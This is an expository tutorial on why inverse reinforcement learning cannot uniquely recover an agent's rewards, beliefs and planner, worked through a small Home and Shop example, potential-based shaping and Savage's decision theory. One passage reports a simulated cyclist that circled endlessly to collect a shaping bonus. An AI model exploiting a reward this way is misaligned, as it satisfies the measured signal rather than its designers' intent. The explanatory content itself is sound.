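# Why behavior and value functions do not uniquely determine an agent's rewards, beliefs and planning

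## What is observed, what is inferred, and a small worked example

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring an agent's reward function, a numerical statement of its goals, from its behavior. For example, an observer might watch a driver choose routes and look for a reward function that explains the choices. Usually, many different reward functions explain the same choices equally well. The choices also depend on what the agent believes about its surroundings and how well it plans. So even knowing what the agent would do in every situation may not be enough to determine its goals.

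An engineer who only wants to imitate an agent does not need its true preferences, as long as the inferred ones help with the imitation (Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Predicting behavior under new conditions is harder. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax has varied little, so past data are a poor guide to what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) instead estimated car buyers' preferences under the existing tax and used them to compute how buyers would behave under other rates. Such a forecast depends on having the right preferences, even though the wrong ones can fit existing behavior perfectly.

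### The decision problem

The standard setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and dynamics $T(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability that the next state is $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. A reward function $R(s,a,s')$ assigns a number to each step and represents what the agent wants for its own sake. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

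One run through the MDP produces a return, the discounted sum of its rewards:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ for an agent that follows $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. The advantage, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, is how much taking $a$ first raises or lowers the expected return compared with following $\pi$ from the start.

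Values in neighboring states constrain each other through the Bellman equations. For an agent that acts as well as possible they read

$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\big], \qquad V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a).$$

For an arbitrary policy, an average over the actions the policy takes replaces the maximum. Each of these recursions has exactly one solution, so anyone who knows the reward, the dynamics and the discount factor can compute a single optimal Q-function. The difficulties in IRL all come from inverting this calculation.

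### Home and Shop

In this example, an agent starts at Home. It can walk to the Shop, for a reward of 0, or stop, for a reward of 1, which ends the run. At the Shop it can buy, for a reward of 4, or leave, for a reward of 0, and either choice ends the run. The discount factor is 0.5, and there are no rewards after the run ends.

The values follow by working backwards. Buying is worth 4 and leaving is worth 0, so $V(\text{Shop}) = 4$. Walking from Home brings no reward now and a value of 4 one step later, so $Q(\text{Home, walk}) = 0 + 0.5 \times 4 = 2$. This is more than $Q(\text{Home, stop}) = 1$, so the agent walks to the shop and buys.

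| State | Action | Reward | Q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | walk | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Home | stop | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Shop | buy | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Shop | leave | 0 | 0 | −4 |

At Home, the agent walks even though stopping has the larger immediate reward. An observer who inferred preferences directly from this choice would conclude that the agent likes walking better than stopping, when the reverse is true. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) regard separating an action's immediate reward from the rewards it leads to as the fundamental challenge of the field.

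Now suppose the observer knows the map, the discount factor and the fact that the agent plans perfectly, and lacks only the four rewards. Seeing the agent walk and buy establishes two inequalities:

$$R_{\text{buy}} \ge R_{\text{leave}}, \qquad R_{\text{walk}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{buy}} \ge R_{\text{stop}}.$$

Every set of four numbers that satisfies both is a possible reward. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) calls the collection of all such rewards the feasible set. It includes the original rewards, but also rewards of 3 for walking, 1 for stopping, 1 for buying and 0 for leaving, which describe an agent that enjoys the walk and cares little about the purchase. The two agents behave identically until the Shop runs out of stock and leaving is the only thing to do there. If they know this in advance, the original agent stops at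 Home, since walking is now worth 0 to it and stopping is worth 1. The other agent still walks to the Shop, because the walk alone is worth 3.

### From reward to policy

The inequalities assumed perfect planning. More generally, an observer must assume something about how a reward turns into behavior. The planner is the map from a reward function to a policy, and it includes all of the agent's skill, bias and error. The behavioral model is the planner that the observer assumes, which may differ from the agent's real one.

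The optimal planner takes only actions with the highest Q-value. A Boltzmann-rational planner allows for mistakes, and makes costly ones rarer than cheap ones:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta Q^*(s,a')\big)}.$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the agent favors higher-value actions. When $\beta$ is near zero, the agent picks almost at random, and as $\beta$ grows, it approaches the optimal planner. With $\beta = 1$, the agent in the example walks about 73% of the time, because the value of walking is 1 higher than that of stopping. Once at the Shop, it buys about 98% of the time, because the value of buying is 4 higher than that of leaving.

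Another common choice is the maximum causal entropy planner. It adds a bonus at every step for spreading probability over several actions, and it includes future bonuses when it evaluates an action. Its policy has the same exponential form, with a "soft" Q-function in place of $Q^*$. In the example, with a weight of 1 on the bonus, the probability of walking rises from 0.731 to 0.733. According to Skalse and Abate, most IRL algorithms assume one of these planners.

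### Too little data, and data that cannot help

An observer of a real agent sees only a finite record of behavior and has to estimate the policy from it, which is routine. Cao and colleagues use the share of visits to a state on which the agent took a given action. This estimate converges to the true probability as long as the agent keeps returning to every state. For the Boltzmann-rational agent at Home, a thousand visits give an estimate of the probability of walking with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. A million visits reduce the error to below 0.05 percentage points.

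Identification concerns what remains unknown after this error has gone to zero. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) gives a formal definition from econometrics. A structure is everything that generates the behavior, including preferences. Two structures are observationally equivalent if they imply the same choice probabilities in every state. The model is identified if no two different structures are observationally equivalent. Otherwise, the reward is at best partially identifiable, and more than one candidate remains even with unlimited data.

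The Home state shows the difference. Suppose the observer knows that $\beta = 1$ and knows the probability of walking exactly. Dividing one choice probability by the other and taking logarithms gives

$$\log \frac{\pi(\text{walk} \mid \text{Home})}{\pi(\text{stop} \mid \text{Home})} = Q(\text{Home, walk}) - Q(\text{Home, stop}) = 1.$$

The probability of walking depends only on the difference between the two Q-values. Adding 10 to the reward for both actions at Home raises the Q-values from 2 and 1 to 12 and 11 but leaves that probability unchanged. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) explains that rewards like these generate data with an identical distribution, so no estimator can tell them apart from the data alone.

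Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) consider agents that collect rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states, or 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in the same states, in a process that never ends. These agents have the same optimal policies in every possible environment, because subtracting 1 from each of the first rewards and dividing by 3 gives the second. Researchers therefore often settle for a reward that is identifiable up to a set of transformations, meaning that the data determine it except for changes in that set. Whether this is good enough depends on which changes the set contains. A change of units will not spoil a prediction, but the extra reward of 10 at Home might. If somebody built a second road to the Shop that bypassed Home, an agent with the extra 10 would have a reason to pass through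 Home anyway.

### Three unknowns and a count

So far the observer has known everything except the reward. In general a policy has three unknowns behind it: the reward $R$, the dynamics $\hat{T}$ that the agent believes in, and the planner $p$ that combines them,

$$\pi = p(R, \hat{T}).$$

The hat matters because an agent plans with its own model of the world, which may be wrong. Economists often remove this unknown by assumption. Magnac and Thesmar, for instance, assume that the agent's expectations match the true probabilities, which they call "quite a strong assumption".

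Counting parameters gives a rough measure of how much a policy leaves undetermined about the reward. Cao and colleagues begin with the easiest case, in which the observer already knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the planner. With $n$ states and $k$ actions in each, a reward for every state and action takes $nk$ numbers. A policy supplies only $n(k-1)$, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves $n$ free numbers, one per state. The Home and Shop example has four rewards and two independent probabilities, so two numbers remain free. The count is not a proof, but Cao and colleagues prove a theorem for the entropy planner that gives the same figure.

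In their comparison, Rawat and Rust also count the discount factor and the dynamics as unknowns. Each of the $nk$ state-action pairs then has $n-1$ free transition probabilities in addition to its reward, for a total of $1 + n^2k$ unknowns. With ten states and four actions, there are 401 unknowns and 30 numbers in a policy. In the example, where each action could in principle lead to Home, to the Shop or to the end, there are 13 unknowns and two numbers in the policy.

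An optimal agent reveals even less. If it never randomizes its actions, the observer of Home and Shop learns which of four possible policies it follows but not how close the decisions were.

These totals leave out the planner. Within the Boltzmann family, the planner adds one number, $\beta$. Without such a family, the planner is a function that assigns a policy to every possible reward, and no finite list of numbers describes it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that even a preference for simple explanations does not determine how much of a policy comes from the planner and how much from the reward.

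### How two fields met the problem

The question is older than machine learning. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether an engineer who observes an optimal controller can recover the cost function it minimizes. Economists came to the question through dynamic discrete choice, the study of how people repeatedly choose among a few options with the future in mind, as in decisions about schooling, jobs or retirement. In 1993 Hotz and Miller showed how to recover differences between the values of the options from observed choice probabilities, as the example above does for walking and stopping. In 1994 Rust stated the general negative result that the data do not identify these models without further restrictions.

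Magnac and Thesmar then showed that choices determine an agent's remaining preferences only after an analyst fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the agent's unobserved preference shocks, and present and future preferences for one reference option. Different assumptions yield different preferences that fit the choices equally well. They also cite Manski's point that a static model can always reproduce the choices of a forward-looking one. In the example, an agent with a discount factor of 0 that gets 2 from the walk itself has exactly the Q-values in the table, so nobody could tell from its choices that it doesn't consider the Shop.

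In machine learning the problem arrived with IRL itself. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called it degeneracy: a large set of rewards makes the observed policy optimal. For rewards $R$ that depend only on the state, their theorem, as Amin and Singh restate it, is that a policy $\pi$ is optimal exactly when

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

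Here $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ are the matrices of transition probabilities under the policy and under action $a$, and $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the vector of state values under the policy. The condition requires that switching to another action never increases the expected value of the next state.

A reward of zero everywhere satisfies the optimality condition for any policy, since both sides are then zero. All actions are equally good under this reward, so every action is optimal, including walking and buying. Amin and Singh show that observing the agent in more environments does not rule out zero reward, because it is consistent with any behavior in every environment. No algorithm can reliably recognize an indifferent agent from its behavior either, because such an agent may happen to act exactly like one with goals. An algorithm that always answered "zero" for that behavior would also answer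 "zero" for the agent with goals, which would be wrong.

The zero-reward solution depends on the optimal planner, which may choose any of the tied actions. With zero reward, a Boltzmann-rational agent would walk half the time, so an observer who sees a Boltzmann-rational agent walk 73% of the time can rule out zero reward. The same observation would not rule out the extra reward at Home.

Ng and Russell proposed choosing, among the rewards that fit, one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, but it is only a convention, and the behavior gives no evidence that the agent's own reward follows it. Kang proves that the standard econometric model, in which the agent always takes its best option but has whims the observer cannot see, implies the same choice probabilities as the entropy planner, in which the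 agent randomizes because it gets a bonus for doing so. The proof requires the whims to follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, on a matching scale. Under those conditions, an observer cannot tell from the states and actions which account of the randomness is true.

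## Adding a potential to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged

Adding 10 to the reward for both actions at Home does not change what the agent does. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a family of changes that includes this one, though it addresses a different problem. Engineers who train agents by trial and error often add bonus rewards for progress, because an agent learns slowly if its only reward comes at the goal. This practice, called reward shaping, can teach the agent the wrong behavior. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters and collected the bonus on every lap.

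*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on the 1999 paper, illustrates the problem with a few states in a row. Every step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and a step toward the goal earns a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back then give a total reward of 2 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, an agent gains more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 when the agent steps back solves this, because the round trip then totals −2, as it did without the bonus.

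### The theorem and its proof

A potential $\Phi$ assigns a number to every state, and assigns zero to any state that ends the run. Potential shaping adds the discounted potential of the next state to the reward and subtracts the potential of the present state:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The theorem of Ng and colleagues is that $R$ and $R'$ have the same optimal policies, whatever the potential and whatever the dynamics.

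To prove it, take any run $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$ and add up the discounted bonuses over its first $N$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The sum telescopes. The step that arrives in $s_1$ adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and the step that leaves $s_1$ subtracts the same amount. The same cancellation happens at every state between the first and the last. The term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ also disappears, because either the run ends in a state with zero potential or it goes on forever and $\gamma^N$ shrinks to zero. The return therefore changes from $G$ to $G - \Phi(s_0)$.

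Now average over all runs that start in state $s$ with action $a$ and then follow a policy $\pi$. They all start in the same state, so they all lose the same amount:

$$Q'^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

This holds for every policy, so the optimal Q-values also fall by $\Phi(s)$. Since $\Phi(s)$ does not depend on the action, whichever action had the highest Q-value in a state still has it, and the optimal policy is unchanged.

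The value $V^\pi(s)$ also falls by $\Phi(s)$, so the advantage $Q - V$ and the difference in value between any two policies stay the same. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies therefore remain near-optimal. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses by differences between Q-values, so it still walks 73% of the time. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the soft Q-function of the entropy planner falls by $\Phi(s)$ too. Shaping therefore does not change the choices of any of the three standard planners. It also accounts for the $n$ free numbers left over when one compares the parameter counts of a reward and a policy, since a potential has one number per state.

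The potential can change over time and still cancel, as long as leaving a state subtracts the same potential that arriving there added. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews a 2012 theorem by Devlin and Kudenko that covers this case.

### Why no other bonus is always safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that a bonus of any other form changes the optimal policy for some choice of dynamics and reward. In a particular environment, such a bonus may still leave the optimal policy unchanged. Suppose the agent, which already walks from Home, gets a bonus of 1.5 for doing so and nothing else changes. It still walks. But if buying were worth only 1, walking would be worth 0.5 without the bonus, and the agent should stop. With the bonus, walking would be worth 2, and the agent would walk.

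For tasks that end, only bonuses derived from a potential are guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. To see why, let $F(s,a,s')$ be a bonus, and suppose two actions lead from $s$ to the same next state but earn different bonuses. Some reward makes the action with the smaller bonus optimal by a margin smaller than the difference between the bonuses. Adding $F$ to that reward makes the action suboptimal. So a bonus with this guarantee can depend only on the two states, and we can write it as $F(s,s')$.

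Next, compare a direct route from $s$ to the end state $e$ with a route that goes through another state $u$. If one route earns a larger total bonus, some reward favors the other route by less than the difference, and the bonus reverses the choice. A safe bonus must therefore satisfy

$$F(s,u) + \gamma F(u,e) = F(s,e).$$

Setting $\Phi(s) = -F(s,e)$ turns this into $F(s,u) = \gamma\Phi(u) - \Phi(s)$, which is potential shaping.

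Both steps depend on being able to choose an environment and a reward in which the bonus changes the optimal policy. If the environment and reward are already fixed, many more bonuses are safe. With the original rewards in Home and Shop, for example, any bonus for walking above −1 leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Bahrpeyma warns against reading the converse as a ban on other bonuses and reviews several that preserve optimal policies under extra assumptions. One method, by Forbes and colleagues, uses the learner's value estimates to correct a bonus whenever it would make a worse action look better.

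An observer who watches an optimal agent in one environment can therefore identify its reward function at best up to potential shaping. Some kinds of data leave only this ambiguity, and others leave more.

### Shaped rewards for Home and Shop

Let the potential be 3 at the Shop and 0 elsewhere. Walking leads to the Shop, so its reward rises by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Buying and leaving both start at the Shop and end where the potential is 0, so the reward for each falls by 3. Stopping neither starts nor ends at the Shop, so its reward stays at 1.

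| Potential | walk | stop | buy | leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 at the Shop | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| equal to V (2 at Home, 4 at the Shop) | 0 | −1 | 0 | −4 |

With the rewards in the second row, the Shop is worth 1, because the agent buys there. Walking is worth 1.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 2, as before, and stopping is worth 1, so the agent still walks and buys. But someone who read the row as a list of the agent's desires would think it enjoys walking for its own sake, more than it enjoys stopping, and hates leaving the Shop empty-handed. The original agent gets nothing from the walk and doesn't mind leaving.

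The third row uses the optimal value function as the potential. The shaped reward is then $R + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, whose average over next states is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, the advantage. Its values are 0, −1, 0 and −4. All the later consequences of an action are part of its immediate reward, so even an agent that looks only one step ahead will walk and buy.

This makes the value function an ideal potential for training. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, a 2026 paper on training models to write proofs, describes such a potential as a template for step-by-step feedback. The bonus is positive while a proof is going well and negative at the first error. The paper does not claim that the theorem's guarantee applies to its own method, because the true value function is unknown.

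The advantage is a poor description of the agent's goals. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) calls it a "heavily entangled" reward, because it measures each action against what the optimal policy would do in the original environment. In the third row, stopping has a reward of −1 only because the agent could have gone to an open shop.

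### What happens when the Shop closes

Suppose the Shop closes and the road to it becomes a dead end. Walking from Home now ends the run with a reward of 0. An agent with the original rewards stops, since stopping earns 1. The behavior of an agent with the shaped rewards depends on how its designer wrote those rewards down.

The shaped reward can be stored as a table with one number for each state and action. The number for walking at Home is 1.5, and it stays 1.5 after the Shop closes. Stopping still gives 1, so the agent walks into the dead end. The shaped reward can instead be computed by applying the shaping formula to each transition, which includes the next state. Walking from Home to the Shop then gives 1.5, but walking from Home to the end of the run gives 0 + 0.5 × 0 − 0 = 0, so the agent correctly stops.

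The difference lies in where the dynamics enter. A reward for a state and an action has to average over the possible next states:

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The old dynamics $T$ are now part of the reward. If new dynamics $T_{\text{new}}$ replace them, the bonus in the table is too large by

$$\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[T(s' \mid s,a) - T_{\text{new}}(s' \mid s,a)\big]\Phi(s').$$

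For walking, this is 0.5 × (3 − 0) = 1.5, because the table still includes a bonus for reaching the Shop, though the agent no longer gets there. The reward for a transition contains no probabilities, and its bonuses cancel along every run, however likely the run is, so new dynamics do not affect the cancellation. Fu and colleagues make the same point for deterministic environments, where a shaped reward for states and actions is generally no longer a shaped version of the original once an action leads to a different state.

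Whether the table for states and actions gives the right choice depends on the size of the change and on the potential. Suppose the road is blocked with probability $p$, and a blocked road ends the run. Walking is then worth $2(1-p)$ and stopping is worth 1, so the agent should stop once $p$ exceeds one half. According to the table, walking is worth $2 - 0.5p$, which is above 1 for every $p$. When the Shop is fully closed, the table gives the wrong choice if the potential at the Shop is above 2 and the right one if it is below 2. An observer who saw the agent only while the Shop was open cannot tell which kind of potential the inferred reward contains.

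With this table, the agent still acts correctly after some changes. If the Shop is open but out of stock, walking still leads there, and the agent must then leave for a reward of −3. Walking is worth 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, so the agent correctly stops. This change removes an action but does not alter where the other actions lead.

The extra 10 at Home works in a similar way. It is potential shaping with a potential of −10 at Home, but without the full formula's penalty of 0.5 × 10 = 5 for arriving there. No action leads to Home in the example, so the penalty never applies. It would matter if the agent started somewhere else and could reach the Shop either through Home or by a road around it. An agent going through Home would lose 5 on arrival and receive 10 one step later, which is discounted to 5, so it would gain nothing from the detour. Without the penalty, it would have a reason to go through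 Home.

A reward for transitions still works only if the discount factor stays the same, because the formula contains it. If $\gamma$ fell to 0.1 with the Shop open, the original agent would stop, since walking would be worth only 0.4, but with the shaped rewards computed for 0.5, walking would be worth 1.6. The observer also needs the correct reward for transitions that never occurred. While the Shop was open, walking from Home never ended the run, so the observer could not learn from behavior that a walk from Home that ends the run should have a reward of 0. For this reason, some IRL methods try to learn the reward and the potential as separate functions.

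### Changes of scale and constant shifts

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every Q-value by that number, so the order of the actions and the optimal policy stay the same. The behavior of a Boltzmann-rational agent does change if $\beta$ is fixed. Doubling the rewards at Home and the Shop raises the difference between the Q-values of walking and stopping from 1 to 2, and the probability of walking from 73% to 88%. An observer can therefore recover the scale of the rewards if they know $\beta$, but otherwise only the product of $\beta$ and the scale.

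Similarly, in utility theory, a person's preferences between gambles determine their utilities only up to a positive scale and an added constant. Skalse and colleagues apply this to preferences between gambles over whole runs, treating the return as the utility. They show that adding a constant to every return amounts to potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state, apart from changes to rewards the agent can never reach.

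In a process that never ends, adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step is potential shaping with the same potential, $\Phi = -c/(1-\gamma)$, in every state. It raises all values by $c/(1-\gamma)$, so a tiny change in reward produces a large change in value when $\gamma$ is close to 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, adding 0.01 to each reward raises every value by 1. Rawat and Rust note that a constant error in the value function does not affect the choice of action. Similarly, Kang shows that if the whims in the econometric model have a positive average instead of zero, every Q-value rises by the same constant and the choice probabilities do not change.

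In a task that ends, adding a constant to every reward can change the optimal policy, because longer runs collect the constant more times. Subtracting 3 from all four rewards in the example makes walking worth −2.5 and stopping worth −2, so the agent stops at once to avoid a second penalty. A positive constant has the opposite effect. *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, a 2026 study of rewards that language models write, warns that repeated bonuses can favor longer runs or a delayed ending.

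### Where the run ends

For the same reason, the potential must be zero wherever a run ends. Otherwise the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ remains in the return, and the agent can influence it by choosing where and when to finish. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent compares $1000\gamma$ with $100 + 10\gamma$ and picks the worse state whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.1.

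A single final state can cause the same problem if runs differ in length. In Home and Shop, if the potential is 10 at the end of the run and 0 elsewhere, stopping is worth 6 and walking only 4.5. The agent receives the leftover potential either way, but it receives it a step sooner by stopping.

The closed-Shop result also depends on this. If the run ended inside the Shop instead of on the road, the formula would still give 1.5 for walking there, because the Shop has a potential of 3. The agent would then make the wrong choice even with a reward for each transition. Anyone who moves a shaped reward to a new environment has to set the potential to zero in every state that now ends the run.

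### Shaping and a learner's first estimates

The theorem concerns optimal policies, which an agent may take a long time to learn. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that shaping can be invisible during learning as well. The result covers Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimated Q-values. After each step, it adjusts one estimate by a fraction $\alpha$ of its error:

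$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big].$$

Two learners have the same experiences, but one receives shaped rewards, while the other receives the original rewards and starts with estimates that are higher by $\Phi(s)$ in every state $s$. Shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the first learner's error. The second learner's higher estimates change its error by the same amount, because the estimate for the next state adds an extra $\gamma\Phi(s')$ and the estimate for the current state subtracts an extra $\Phi(s)$. Both learners therefore make the same adjustment, and their estimates continue to differ by $\Phi(s)$.

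In the example, suppose $\alpha = 1$ and the learner with shaped rewards starts with estimates of zero. It walks, then buys, and sets its estimates for those actions to 1.5 and 1. The other learner starts with estimates of 3 for both actions at the Shop. When it walks, it sets its estimate for walking to 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. When it buys, it sets its estimate for buying to 4. The learners' estimates agree at Home and differ by 3 at the Shop, as they did at the start.

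If both agents choose actions based on the differences between their estimates, as most standard methods do, they have the same choice probabilities at every stage. An observer could watch them learn from the beginning and still not know whether an agent gets a reward for approaching the Shop or started out with high expectations of it.

Bahrpeyma cautions that this equivalence does not automatically extend to learners that use neural networks. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross small grid worlds while seeing only nearby squares. In a world with lava, a potential based on the shortest path to the goal sped up learning. One based on straight-line distance did not, and it more than doubled deaths in the lava early in training. The potentials were zero at final states, including lava, and negative everywhere else, so falling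 into the lava brought an immediate bonus. Halfway to the goal, this bonus was about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step forward.

The bonuses still cancel over a whole run, and falling into the lava is never optimal. But an observer who assumed these agents were already acting optimally could wrongly infer from their early deaths that they prefer lava.

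## The same values and choices from different rewards and different dynamics

Potential shaping changes the reward but not the dynamics. If the observer also doesn't know what the agent believes about the dynamics, many more explanations fit. An agent may walk from Home because it wants to buy something at the Shop, or because it likes walking and doesn't know that the road leads anywhere.

### A reward to fit any dynamics

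The Bellman equation computes Q-values from a reward and a set of dynamics. Solving it for the reward instead gives

$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat{T}(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

As before, $\hat{T}$ is the dynamics the agent believes in. The right-hand side is defined for any Q-function and any dynamics, so each pair of the two fits exactly one reward function over states and actions.

When we substitute this reward and $\hat{T}$ into the Bellman equation, the discounted value of the next state cancels, leaving $Q$. The Bellman equation has only one solution, so $Q$ is the optimal Q-function for this reward and these dynamics. The same argument works for the entropy planner, with soft values in place of the ordinary ones.

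In Home and Shop, walking has a Q-value of 2 and the Shop has a value of 4. If an agent expects walking to lead to the Shop with probability $q$ and otherwise to end the run, its reward for walking must be $2 - 0.5 \times 4q = 2 - 2q$.

| Where the agent thinks walking leads | Discounted value of the next state | Reward for walking |
|---|---|---|
| to the Shop | 2 | 0 |
| to the Shop half the time, otherwise to the end of the run | 1 | 1 |
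| back to Home | 1 | 1 |
| to the end of the run | 0 | 2 |

All four agents value walking at 2, stopping at 1, buying at 4 and leaving at 0. They have the same V, Q and policy. The original agent, in the first row, gets nothing from the walk and wants to buy. The agent in the last row enjoys the walk and expects nothing after it. The two agents in between have identical rewards but different beliefs, so even someone who knew their rewards could not work out their beliefs from their values or choices.

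The agents behave differently from one another once they learn where the road leads. If all four are Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$ and find out that the road always leads to the Shop, the first still walks 73% of the time, the second and third 88%, and the fourth 95%. If they instead find out that the road is a dead end, the figures are 27%, 50% and 73%, in the same order.

The earlier example with ten states and four actions had 401 unknowns, while a policy contains only 30 numbers, which leaves a gap of 371. The freedom to choose the dynamics accounts for 360 of these, and each choice comes with its own reward. The other 11 are the level of the Q-values in each of the ten states and the discount factor.

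### Valued for itself or for what it leads to

People want some things for their own sake and others, such as money, mostly for what they lead to. A value function gives only the sum of these two kinds of value. The Shop's value of 4 could come from a reward of 4 for buying and nothing afterwards, or from no reward for buying and a belief that the purchase leads to a state worth 8 one step later.

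In chess, for example, Rawat and Rust note that a program's reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A well-trained value function still assigns high values to positions with an extra queen, because they usually lead to wins. Someone who saw these values but didn't know the rules of chess could conclude that the program is rewarded for having extra queens.

Knowing the dynamics removes this ambiguity, provided the agent believes in the same dynamics. The observer can then subtract the discounted value of the next state from each Q-value to get the reward. This also rules out potential shaping, because shaping would change the Q-values the observer sees. If the reward also depends on which state comes next, the subtraction gives only its average over the possible next states, and successor redistribution can still change the individual rewards.

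The state values $V$ alone are less informative, even when the dynamics are known. Suppose an observer knows where each action leads, that Home is worth 2 and that the Shop is worth 4. Then the reward for walking is at most 0, the reward for stopping is at most 2, and at least one of them equals its limit. The observer can't tell which, because $V(\text{Home})$ doesn't determine which action is best.

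Rawat and Rust describe GLADIUS, a 2025 method by Kang and colleagues that applies the subtraction to real data. One neural network estimates the Q-values, using an assumed reward for one action in each state to set their level. A second network estimates the expected value of the next state from observed transitions. The estimated reward is the Q-value minus the discounted expected value of the next state. The method does not require explicit transition probabilities, which makes it practical when there are a great many states. But because the transitions come from the real world, it subtracts the value of what actually follows an action, even when the agent expected something else. The agent that thinks walking ends the run walks purely for pleasure, but the method would estimate its reward for walking as 2 − 2 = 0.

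### Only the product of probability and utility shows

Decision theorists met the same problem in choices that people make only once. Suppose somebody can have one of two tickets. One pays a prize if it rains tomorrow and the other pays the same prize if it stays dry. Standard theory says that people rank such options, called acts, by their expected utility,

$$\sum_s p(s)\,u\big(s, f(s)\big),$$

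where $p(s)$ is the person's probability for state $s$, $f(s)$ is what the act $f$ delivers in that state and $u$ is the utility of receiving it there. Every term is a probability multiplied by a utility, so doubling one and halving the other changes nothing. More generally, any other probabilities $q$ will fit the same choices, as long as they are positive wherever $p$ is, if the utilities change to

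$$u'(s,x) = \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(s,x).$$

Let winning nothing have a utility of 0 in either kind of weather. These three people then make the same choices among all such tickets:

| Probability of rain, dry | Utility of the prize in rain, dry | Products |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 4, 2 | 2, 1 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 2.5, 5 | 2, 1 |
| 2/3, 1/3 | 3, 3 | 2, 1 |

They all prefer the rain ticket. The first person has no idea what the weather will be but would enjoy the prize twice as much in the rain. The second is fairly sure that it will rain but would enjoy the prize more on a dry day. Even if we asked how much utility each would give up for a ticket, their answers would be the same.

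Observing a sequence of choices does not solve the problem. Suppose an agent at Home thinks that the road is open only half the time and that a blocked road ends the run. At the Shop it gets 8 for buying and 4 for leaving, and its other rewards are unchanged. Walking is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 8 = 2, as before, and buying is still worth 4 more than leaving. A Boltzmann-rational agent with these rewards and this belief has the same policy as the original agent, although its Q-values at the Shop are 8 and 4 instead of 4 and 0.

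### Savage's assumption and its critics

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the best-known solution in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He listed conditions that a reasonable person's preferences should satisfy and derived both a probability and a utility from preferences that satisfy them. To get a unique probability, he assumed that a given consequence has the same utility in every state. Only the person in the third row of the table satisfies this assumption. If this assumption holds, a person who prefers the rain ticket must think rain is more likely.

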